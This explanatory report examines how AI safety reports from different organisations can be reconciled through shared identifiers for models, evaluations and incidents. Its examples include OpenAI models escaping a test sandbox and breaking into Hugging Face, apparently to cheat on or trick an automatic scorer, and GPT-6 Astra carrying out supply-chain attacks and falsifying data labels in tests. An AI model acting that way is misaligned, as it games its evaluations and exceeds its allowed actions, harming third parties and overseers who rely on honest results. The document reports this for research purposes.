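# Reconciling safety reports from different AI developers through shared identifiers

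## Why safety reports about the same model or incident disagree

AI safety reports describe what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what happened when something went wrong. Many organisations publish or file them, often about the same model or event. The company that built a model tests it, and a government institute and an outside evaluator may test it too. A regulator may receive a filing about it, and a member of the public may enter it in an incident database. Each chooses its own format and tests, and sometimes its own name for the model. When two reports seem to disagree, a reader may therefore be unable to tell whether they are about the same model or event.

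Reconciling reports means establishing which records are about the same thing, which findings a reader can fairly compare, and which disagreements remain after that. No complete scheme for doing this across organisations seems to exist. Some parts are in use and others are proposals. For the rest, the obvious models come from software security and drug safety, where people have had the same problem for decades.

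### Who reports, and in what form

Developers know their own models best. When they release one, they usually publish a system card or model card that describes the results of safety tests, the risks they see and the safeguards they have added. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists these cards among half a dozen kinds of document in use at the time, including data sheets and "reward reports".

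After a failure, a developer may also publish a report on the incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or to a breach of policy. One incident in July 2026 led to an unusually large number of reports, five in six weeks, and they disagree. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, published their own 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

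METR and Redwood are independent evaluators and need a developer's permission to see anything that is not public. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models and publish evaluation reports. Test scores also appear on leaderboards, in benchmark papers and on company blogs. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 102,000 scores covering 5,816 models.

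Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor take reports about any company's systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security bodies and databases like these. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many identified the model only by name, though developers told the researchers that they also need the version and the product through which the user reached it. The organisations that receive such reports rarely pass them on.

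Regulators receive filings that the public may never see. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The largest developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains.

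### Why a name is not an identifier

All of these documents are reports, meaning published or filed documents in which an organisation states safety findings about a model or an incident. A finding is one claim within a report, such as a score, a risk level or a statement of what happened. A record is a structured, machine-readable entry that states a finding or describes an incident. For example, a finding might be a sentence on page 40 of a PDF, and its record would be a row with separate fields for the model, test, score and date. A record's referent is the actual model, evaluation or incident it is about.

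To link two records, somebody has to show that they refer to the same thing, and names are unreliable evidence of that. A hospital ward may have two patients called Maria Silva at the same time, and one of them may come back next year under a married name. Nurses therefore identify patients by the number on their wristbands, which the hospital gives to only one patient. That number is an identifier, a string assigned under a stated rule so that it refers to one thing.

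Reports mostly identify AI models by name, but one model can have several names. Reuel and colleagues found that results for one model may appear under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", depending on who published them. Identification is harder in the Hugging Face case because the main model had no public name. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it "Internal Model 1", or IM1. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the METR and Redwood report, calls the main model the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. These are almost certainly the same model, since each is the unreleased one that did most of the attacking, alongside the released GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers have to infer this from the model's role, and a computer matching records by name would treat IM1 and HPIM as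 two models.

### Five causes of disagreement

Reports can seem to disagree because they refer to different things, because they use different methods, definitions or evidence, or because they really do contradict each other about the same fact. Shared identifiers help a lot with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

In the simplest case, reports seem to disagree because they describe different models or incidents. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model had escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment for testing) and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. One day later it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which it blamed on GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats these as separate incidents, but a hurried reader could mistake them for one and wonder why accounts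 of what the model did outside the sandbox differ so much. Giving each incident its own identifier, and quoting it in every report, would prevent this confusion.

Reports on the same model can disagree because they use different methods. Reuel and colleagues take the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, and trace it to accuracy on one part of one version, MATH-500. A second laboratory could get a lower score on other MATH problems without contradicting that result. Headline scores from collections of safety tests can mislead in the same way, since these collections give separate results for each category of risk and a headline may quote only one. An identifier for the exact test and scoring rule makes such differences visible and stops people from comparing the scores by accident, though it does not make them comparable. Few such comparisons are possible at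 present, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined had only one reporter. Where several organisations had reported, their scores often diverged.

Different definitions and thresholds also make incident reports disagree. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, and the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Yet a California official told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law mostly requires reports of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. A researcher who counted California's mandatory incident reports would therefore miss an event that OpenAI itself calls a "warning shot".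 With a shared identifier, the researcher could at least see that the state and the company were referring to the same event and had applied different tests to it.

The reporting threshold may also change. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations he released on 18 November would expand incident reporting. If the legislature adopts these proposals, a count of California incidents from 2026 and one from a later year will use different definitions, and a rise between the two may mean very little.

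Reporters who agree on the method and the definition may still have looked at different evidence. Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs, which held more than 17,000 recorded events, which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI had evidence from the agents' side and was able to identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The two August reports differ in a similar way. OpenAI covered the incident's whole two months, though in less depth than METR did, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts, virtually all of them from 7 to 13 July, the week that OpenAI had defined as in scope. OpenAI therefore dates the first entry on the agents' improvised message board to 12 May, whereas Greenblatt's account begins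 on 8 July, when an agent set up a new one. Neither date is wrong, and Greenblatt says that the May activity was out of scope and that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. A shared identifier would show readers that both reports concern the same incident, but they would still have to judge how far to trust a close look at one week over a broader look at two months.

The remaining disagreements are plain contradictions. OpenAI writes that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, while ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* gives 198 of 989. Forlini reports the unsolved share as 22%, which matches 898 but not 989, so ITPro probably mixed up the digits. Few contradictions can be checked against a third figure in this way.

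Some disagreements disappear when more evidence comes out. In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had described "a materially different attack path" from OpenAI's. OpenAI's longer account in August includes elements of both versions, which suggests that each company had at first described the part it could see.

The accounts of the agents' motive are harder to reconcile. OpenAI calls attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some of the difference is emphasis, since OpenAI also describes the agents' worry about the scorer. But the two accounts point to somewhat different faults in the model,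 and someone would have to check the transcripts to decide between them, even if every model, test and incident had a perfect identifier.

### What reconciliation is not

Reconciliation differs from harmonisation, which means making everyone use the same test, scoring rule and threshold for a reportable incident. Harmonisation prevents some disagreements, and the November recommendations in California lean towards it, since they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. However, it does not help with reports that already exist, and it rules out second methods, which are often worth having when they give a different answer. If METR and Redwood had been required to investigate exactly as OpenAI did, there might be no second interpretation of the motive.

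Aggregation means averaging results or otherwise reducing them to one figure. This can work for repeated measurements of one quantity, but it is a poor way to treat a disagreement that nobody has explained yet. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports that three OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, while The Indian Express reports two. The average, two and a half, can't be the true count and wouldn't help an investigator explain the difference. Someone reconciling the two reports would keep both figures, link them to the same incident, and notice that OpenAI's July statement referred to a combination of models "including" the two it described, which leaves room for a third.

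A tool from Reuel and colleagues already does part of this for test scores. It matches the various names for a model or benchmark to one stable identifier, keeps a running list of aliases (stated links between identifiers or names that refer to the same thing), and flags where different organisations' scores diverge. No tool for incidents seems to be as far along.

### The question of a central store

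A central database would be the tidy solution. All parties would submit their records to it, and its copy would count if a developer's own file differed. One office could number every model and incident as it came in, which would make much of the matching automatic. There are still reasons to ask whether reconciliation can work without a central database.

Much of the material is confidential. SB 53 provides for developers to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk in confidence, according to the bill text that the law firm Sidley hosts. Kolt and colleagues proposed giving facts about how a developer trains its models to government alone, but sharing findings about risks with other developers and outside experts too. A single store would have to withhold different information from different readers, some of whom would also contribute to it.

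The contributors are also rivals. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have shared some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, since they signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. They share only three categories of this information, under legal arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that such sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitor's gain.

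It is also unclear who would own the store. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law with provisions on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A developer that operates in all of these places may have to report one incident to several authorities, none of which can tell the others where to keep their files.

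## Identifying a model

If no central office assigns identifiers to models, each organisation has to describe the model it tested in enough detail for others to recognise it. This is difficult because "the same model" can mean several things. Two evaluators who both write about GPT-6 Astra may have tested different weights, or the same weights with different safeguards.

### Five levels of identity

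The broadest level is the family, a group of models with a shared name. Families can overlap. GPT-6 Astra shares the GPT-6 name with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers in their own appendix. It also shares the Astra name with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A named version, such as GPT-6 Astra, is narrower, but the developer can still change what the name refers to.

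A checkpoint is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns, saved at one point in training. One checkpoint can have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations with identical weights.

Users interact with a deployed system, which is a checkpoint plus the instructions, safeguards, tools and settings it is served with. The instructions usually start with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request. The safeguards often include classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous requests and block them. The settings include the numerical precision of the weights and how much the model may reason before answering.

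A deployed system can contain a second checkpoint. Claude Fable 5 routes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An evaluator who tests Fable 5 on these topics may therefore be grading answers from Opus 4.8.

The last level is the agent, a product that gives a deployed system a job, tools and permission to act. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.1. Other companies build agents too. Longpre and colleagues mention the code editor Cursor as one place people use Claude.

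| Level | Example | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Family | GPT-6 | Size, training and abilities |
| Named version | GPT-6 Astra | The checkpoint, if the developer updates the model under the same name |
| Checkpoint | The weights behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards, system prompt, precision and routing |
| Deployed system | Fable 5.1 as the public gets it | The tools and permissions that an agent adds |
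| Agent | Claude Security | The user's data and the task |

### Which findings carry over

Facts about training describe the checkpoint, so they apply to everything built on it. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are built on the same checkpoint, so both have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

Findings about capability are more complicated. If a deployed system does something dangerous in a test, then its checkpoint is capable of it. Any other system that serves the same checkpoint without effective safeguards is probably capable of it too. If the system doesn't do it, the checkpoint may still be capable, because a safeguard may have blocked it or the tester may have given the system poor tools.

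For example, in a December 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked three OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, to take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The successes show what the two Astra models can do without safeguards on a network with no human defenders, but not that a customer could get the public Astra to do the same. Sol's failure is weaker evidence of what its weights can do, because AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human help could improve results.

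The same test shows that one model's results may not apply to another in its family. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. A journalist could correctly write that "Astra" can take over the network, since both models can, but writing that "Astra" needs about 15 hours would understate GPT-6 Astra's time by a factor of nearly three.

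Findings about refusals and resistance to misuse apply to the deployed system. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its consumer site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, although the weights were the same. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to Astra without system-level safeguards, but tested the model's behaviour towards teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place. Putting both sets of scores in one table under "GPT-6 Astra" would mix results from two deployed systems.

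Results also depend on the model's settings. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, looked for signs in Astra's written reasoning that the model knew it was in a test. It found them in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the next level up. Apollo also tested a "near-final" version of Astra rather than the released one. In one simulation, this version falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Even a little further training could change such a low rate a lot, so the figure applies to the released model only if the two versions were very close.

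### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a checkpoint, but they are different models if "model" means the deployed system. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with some of these safeguards relaxed, to vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for its assessment of catastrophic risk and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so the judgement applies to them too. Whether a member of the public can get this help from Fable 5.1 depends on how well its safeguards work, which has to be tested on Fable itself.

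The name Mythos 5.1 seems to cover more than one deployed system. Anthropic writes in one place that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, which probably describes the system vetted customers receive. In another place it writes that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards", which probably describes the system Anthropic tested.

Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version from training, which has no safeguards and presumably has different weights. Anthropic used this version to test whether the model would run influence campaigns. It scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Outside testers may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Anthropic states which configuration it evaluated in each part of the card, but only in the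 prose, so a record that kept only the model's name and score would omit it.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise, for instance by inserting malicious code into open-source software to reach the people who rely on it (a supply-chain attack).

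AISI published its own account on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, were off.

These figures therefore do not measure how often the public version of Astra would do the same. Evaluators turn classifiers off deliberately. OpenAI explains that AISI did so in a different test, of GPT-5.6 Sol, to measure the model's underlying capability. But a record of the Astra result that did not mention that the classifiers were off would seriously mislead a company deciding whether to use the product.

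OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, has lower numbers for what appears to be the same evaluation. It gives 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear why the other source has 29.2% rather than 12%. AISI may have run further tests, used other scenarios, counted differently or had a later checkpoint. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the news report gives a checkpoint identifier, which would have shown whether AISI had a later checkpoint and whether the "GPT-6 Astra" it tested in December had the same weights as the pre-release model.

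### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compute an identifier from the files using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

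A large model comes as many files, which may include dozens of weight files, a configuration file, the vocabulary that splits text into units for the model, and a template for formatting conversations. To identify the whole set, one can hash each file, list the file names and hashes in a manifest sorted by name, and then hash the manifest. If two manifests have the same hash, every file in them is identical. If the hashes differ, comparing the manifests line by line shows which files differ. For example, an evaluator might find that only the conversation template has changed, which would explain a difference in refusals even though the weights are the same.

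Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed with Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Git gives every saved change, or commit, an identifier computed from the files, the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. For very large files, the repository contains a small pointer with the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit also identifies the exact weights. Commit identifiers are convenient because they already exist, but one checkpoint can have several. The identifier changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the model's description, and two repositories with identical weights have different commits. A branch name such as "main" can refer to different weights over time, because it points to the branch's newest commit.

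A package URL adds the model's location. Package URLs are a standard format for naming software, and the form for Hugging Face models is "pkg:huggingface/[organisation]/[model name]@[commit identifier]". Software security tools already use them to match components with known vulnerabilities. If the owner deletes the repository, the package URL no longer locates the model, but a manifest hash still identifies any surviving copy.

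The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format and software for signing models. The format combines a list of file hashes with a digital signature over that list, which ties the files to whoever signed them.

SPDX 3 and CycloneDX, two standards for software bills of materials (machine-readable lists of the parts in a product), also cover AI. SPDX 3 has an entry type for AI models, with fields for the kind of model, its training, its limitations and an assessment of its safety risk. It can also link a model to its training datasets. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, and can attach a model card to each. Both formats can hold file hashes and package URLs. CycloneDX also has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors and variants, which is useful because so many open models are modified copies of others.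 Both formats are already used for ordinary software, and they could hold most of the information a safety record needs about an open model. Neither defines what counts as one model, so the person filling in the entry has to decide.

Hashes are too strict for some purposes. The main example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose the weights in one block lie between −1.27 and 1.27, and an 8-bit format allows 255 evenly spaced values in that range, 0.01 apart. A weight of 0.4237 then becomes 0.42. No weight changes by more than 0.005, and because some go up and others down, many of the errors cancel when the model adds up thousands of products, so its answers barely change. But the file now contains different bytes, so its hash is completely different from the original's. If somebody quantises the original again with slightly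 different blocks, the result has a third hash.

Matching hashes prove that two evaluators had the same files, but different hashes don't prove that they had different weights, because converting weights to another file format or dividing them among a different number of files changes the hashes without altering a single weight. A quantised copy should have its own identifier, linked to the original checkpoint by the label "quantised from". The two identifiers should not be treated as aliases, because the copies can behave differently. The differences grow as the precision falls. For example, a 4-bit format has only 16 values for each block. It would be reasonable to assume that a quantised copy has roughly the original's capabilities, but riskier to assume that it refuses exactly the same borderline requests.

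### Closed weights

Outsiders cannot hash a model's weights if they cannot download them. They can only identify the model by the name they send to the developer's API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Some of these names include a date. For example, "gpt-4-0613" is the GPT-4 version of 13 June 2023, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. If a name has no date, the developer can switch it to a different version. In June 2023 OpenAI switched "gpt-4" from its March version to its June version, and programs using that name began to receive answers from the new version without any change to their code. A report from that summer that identifies the model only as "gpt-4" could therefore be about either version.

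The problem also affects developers' own reports. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in its Astra card may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values published at launch. So the GPT-5.6 Sol used as a baseline for Astra may differ slightly from the version OpenAI described at launch. Even with a dated name, readers have to trust the developer, because outsiders cannot see whether the weights have changed, and the developer may change the safeguards around them without changing the date.

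A developer could identify a closed model more exactly, without revealing anything about its weights, by using a standard cryptographic method called a commitment. The scheme below combines well-known parts but is not based on one already in use.

1. The developer computes the manifest hash of the checkpoint, *m*. It must do this on the unencrypted weights, in a fixed file layout, because encrypting or rearranging the same weights would give a different hash.
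2. It picks a random 256-bit number, *s*, called a salt, and keeps it secret.
3. It computes *c* = SHA-256(*s* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one string follows the other.
4. It publishes *c* next to an opaque identifier, such as "examplelab:ckpt-4821", in a statement with its digital signature.

The developer gives each evaluator access to the model and a signed statement that the API is serving ckpt-4821. If two evaluators compare their statements and find that the identifiers and the values of *c* match, the developer has told both of them that they tested the same checkpoint, without either seeing the weights or learning the model's internal name. With such an identifier, readers of the August reports on the Hugging Face attack could have determined whether IM1 and HPIM were the same model.

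The developer cannot later claim that *c* stood for a different checkpoint, since it would have to find another salt and manifest hash that give the same result. In a dispute, the developer can show the salt and the weights to an auditor, who repeats the calculation.

Without the salt, anyone who had obtained a copy of the weights could confirm which public identifier they belonged to. The salt matters more if the developer makes a second commitment to the deployed system, including its precision, system prompt and safeguards. Nobody can guess billions of weights, but some of these settings have very few possible values. Without the salt, an outsider who knew everything else could hash one description with "cyber classifiers: on" and another with "cyber classifiers: off" and see which hash matched the published one.

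A commitment binds the developer to a statement about some weights, but it does not prove that the API was running those weights. A dishonest developer, or one with a badly configured server, could give two evaluators the same identifier but different models. Honest mistakes of this kind are plausible. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

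### Testing what an API serves

Researchers have developed statistical tests for a closely related problem. Many companies serve open-weight models trained by others, and a company could save money by secretly substituting a smaller or more heavily quantised model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such a substitution as a comparison of two samples. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Some difference is normal because language models give varying answers to the same prompt. A common way to judge the difference is to pool the answers, split them at random many times, and see how often the two groups differ as much as the original sets did. The researchers also released a million answers from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions, so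 that others could develop better tests.

Such a test can wrongly flag an honest provider, which is a false alarm, or miss a real substitution. Its power is the share of real substitutions it detects. Auditors choose the false-alarm rate in advance. At a rate of 5%, an auditor who tests 100 honest providers should expect to flag about five of them. Taking more samples increases power at the same false-alarm rate, but more samples cost more and are easier for a provider to notice.

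Providers might try to evade the tests by using the substitute for only some requests, or by recognising an auditor's unusual prompts and sending those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the second possibility and proposes a test meant to be accurate and hard to evade while using few queries. It ranks the API's answers against those of the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. One trial replaces a growing share of answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, with answers from a 4-bit copy, which is a hard case because both come from the same checkpoint.

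*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods against quantisation, random substitution and providers that evade benchmarks, and ended by discussing hardware as an alternative. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed statement of what is running inside it. In principle this would close the gap in the commitment scheme, because the chip could confirm the hash of the weights it had loaded. Cai and colleagues note that security has to be traded against speed and providers' willingness to adopt such hardware.

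Honest providers use different hardware and settings, so a test sensitive enough to catch a substitute may also flag honest providers. A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), addresses this problem. It first adjusts for differences in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. It then counts the answers that the trusted copy would be very unlikely to give and compares the count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups. On real providers of two model families, the test stayed within its limit for false alarms at all 26 of the honest services that the paper classes as "plain". When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected it after a few hundred requests, which cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

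This is good evidence that checking an open model now takes few resources. The test is less useful for safety records because it deliberately ignores differences in how providers serve the model. A pass suggests that the checkpoint is right, but the deployed system may still differ from the one in a safety report. *API-TAIL* also needs a local copy of the weights to score the answers, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. Two evaluators of a closed model could still send it the same prompts with the same settings and compare the answers. If the answers differed clearly, the evaluators would know that they had tested different systems, but not whether the weights or the safeguards were responsible.

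### Matching names in existing reports

Most published reports identify models only by name, so somebody has to match the names afterwards. The tool from Reuel and colleagues first looks for the exact name in its list of aliases. If that fails, it looks again, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Then it removes a few known endings, such as those that mark a quantised copy or an upload format. It leaves any name that still has no match unchanged in the data and flags it for a person to review.

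In the paper's worked example, the tool changes "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" to "openai/gpt-4o", puts the date in a separate field for variants, and keeps the original name. By the same rule, "gpt-4-0613" would become "openai/gpt-4" with "0613" as its variant. Readers can then find all the results for GPT-4 under one identifier, and can still look up an exact version by its date if the original report gave one.

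To measure accuracy, Reuel and colleagues drew 200 names of each type at random and checked the matches by hand. The tool was right for 98.3% of models. None of their percentages is possible with exactly 200 cases, so they presumably left some names out of the calculation. They also note that they refined the matching rules on the full dataset, so names from elsewhere may be harder to match.

The more important limit is that the tool's main identifier corresponds to a named version, and the tool deliberately merges quantised copies with their originals. This suits a reader comparing scores on mathematics tests, but it can merge too much for a safety finding, because models with the same identifier may have different safeguards, system prompts or routing. In the GPT-4o example, the source record lists the platform that served the model as "unknown", and better name matching cannot recover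 details the evaluator did not record.

The tool did less well with the names of tests. It matched 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks correctly.

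## Identifying an evaluation and its result

A test's name usually leaves out even more detail than a model's name. Two laboratories can both report a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, even though they used different questions, instructions and scoring rules. To compare the scores, a reader has to know which evaluation each laboratory used. An evaluation is a test with its tasks and scoring rules. The reader also has to tell runs apart. A run is one execution of an evaluation on one deployed system at one time. A result is a number or rating derived from a run, and one run can have several results.

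### What has to match

Two scores measure the same thing only if the runs behind them match in every respect that could noticeably change the score. The main ones are:

| What must match | How two runs might differ |
|---|---|
| Task set and version | One uses the original questions, the other a corrected or shortened edition |
| Split | One covers the whole test, the other only the algebra questions |
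| Harness (the software that gives a model its tasks, lets it act and scores the result) | Two programs present the same questions differently |
| Prompting | One prompt includes five worked examples, the other none |
| Sampling settings | The temperature or the maximum length of an answer differs |
| Budget | One agent may spend $5 on a task, the other $500 |
| Tools | Only one model can run code or search the web |
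| Scoring rule | One counts only the first attempt, the other the best of five |

Two organisations can make the same measurement, and a score is more convincing if they do. Readers still need to know who ran each test, because a developer has an interest in a good score, and because when two organisations report the same score, one may have copied it from the other.

Runs that match on all of these points can still give slightly different scores. But if the gap is larger than chance would explain, the reader can rule out the method and look for another cause, such as a change in the model.

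### The Every Eval Ever record

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for evaluation results and maintain a public repository that uses it. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, or standard tests. Each record is a JSON file, a kind of text file that both people and programs can read. The format has five blocks:

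1. The source block identifies who produced the result and whether they were the model's developer or a third party. It also shows whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
2. The model block has the model's identifier, in the form "developer/model", and the platform or local software that served it.
3. The configuration block is for settings such as the temperature, the maximum answer length, the prompt template and, for agents, the tools and limits.
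4. The results block has one entry for each metric, with the score, its possible range, any margin of error, and whether a lower number is better. Without that last field, a program could not tell that 0.31 might be a good score for toxicity and a poor one for coding.
5. The optional instance-level block is a second file with every question, answer and mark. It includes a hash of each question and its reference answer, so that a researcher can match questions between two files even if their numbering differs.

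Batzner and colleagues list no field for safeguards in the model block. An evaluator who turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, as AISI did, would have to note this under "additional details", where another program might not check for it.

Reuel and colleagues reproduce a real record, in which the software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, on difficult science questions. A shortened version looks like this:

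```json
{
  "evaluation_id": "gpqa-diamond/moonshotai_Kimi-K2-Thinking/1777497427.2641459",
  "source_metadata": {
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party",
    "source_organization_name": "Writer, Inc."
  },
  "model_info": { "id": "moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking" },
  "eval_library": { "version": "0.3.0", "name": "wasp" },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_name": "GPQA Diamond",
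      "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-04-18T08:11:09Z",
      "source_data": { "hf_repo": "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond" },
      "metric_config": {
        "metric_id": "accuracy",
        "max_score": 1.0,
        "lower_is_better": false
      },
      "score_details": { "score": 0.8434 }
    }
  ]
}
```

"Wasp" is Writer's own harness. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 0.8434 means the model got 167 right. Writer ran the test on 18 April 2026. The long number at the end of the first line is the record's creation time in seconds since the start of 1970, which converts to 29 April.

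The record is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show which version of the questions Writer used or give a margin of error. The questions came from a copy of GPQA Diamond in somebody else's Hugging Face repository, and the record has no commit identifier for that copy. If the 198 questions are a random sample of those the test's creators might have asked, the standard error is √(0.843 × 0.157 ÷ 198), or about 2.6 percentage points. A model that scored 82% on the same questions might therefore be just as good.

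A valid record can contain much less than this. It needs a source, a harness, a model, a result and a few administrative fields, but the temperature, prompt, tools and budget are optional. Batzner and colleagues made them optional so that the repository could include older results whose settings nobody had published. This is sensible for a repository intended to have wide coverage, but it means two valid records may not contain enough information for a reader to compare them.

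In practice, much of this information is missing. Results reach the repository in 31 formats, and when Batzner and colleagues gave each format equal weight, on average only 23% of entries included the temperature and 27% the platform that served the model. When they counted every result equally, only about 2% included the platform. This share is much lower because a few large sources dominate the repository. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and papers seldom report such details in a form that a program can read.

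### Why the identifiers are random

Each file in the repository gets a UUID, a random string so long that two people are extremely unlikely to generate the same one. It contains no information about the test. The main alternative would be to list the settings (model, benchmark, split, harness, temperature and so on) in a fixed order and hash the list. Two evaluators with the same settings would then get the same identifier without contacting each other, and duplicates would be obvious.

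Batzner and colleagues rejected this approach because no fixed list of settings reliably identifies a single run. If an evaluator repeats a test with the same settings and gets a different score, both runs have the same fingerprint. Missing information causes the same problem. If one laboratory tests a model at a temperature of 0 and another at a temperature of 1, and neither reports it, the temperature is blank in both lists and the two different runs get the same fingerprint.

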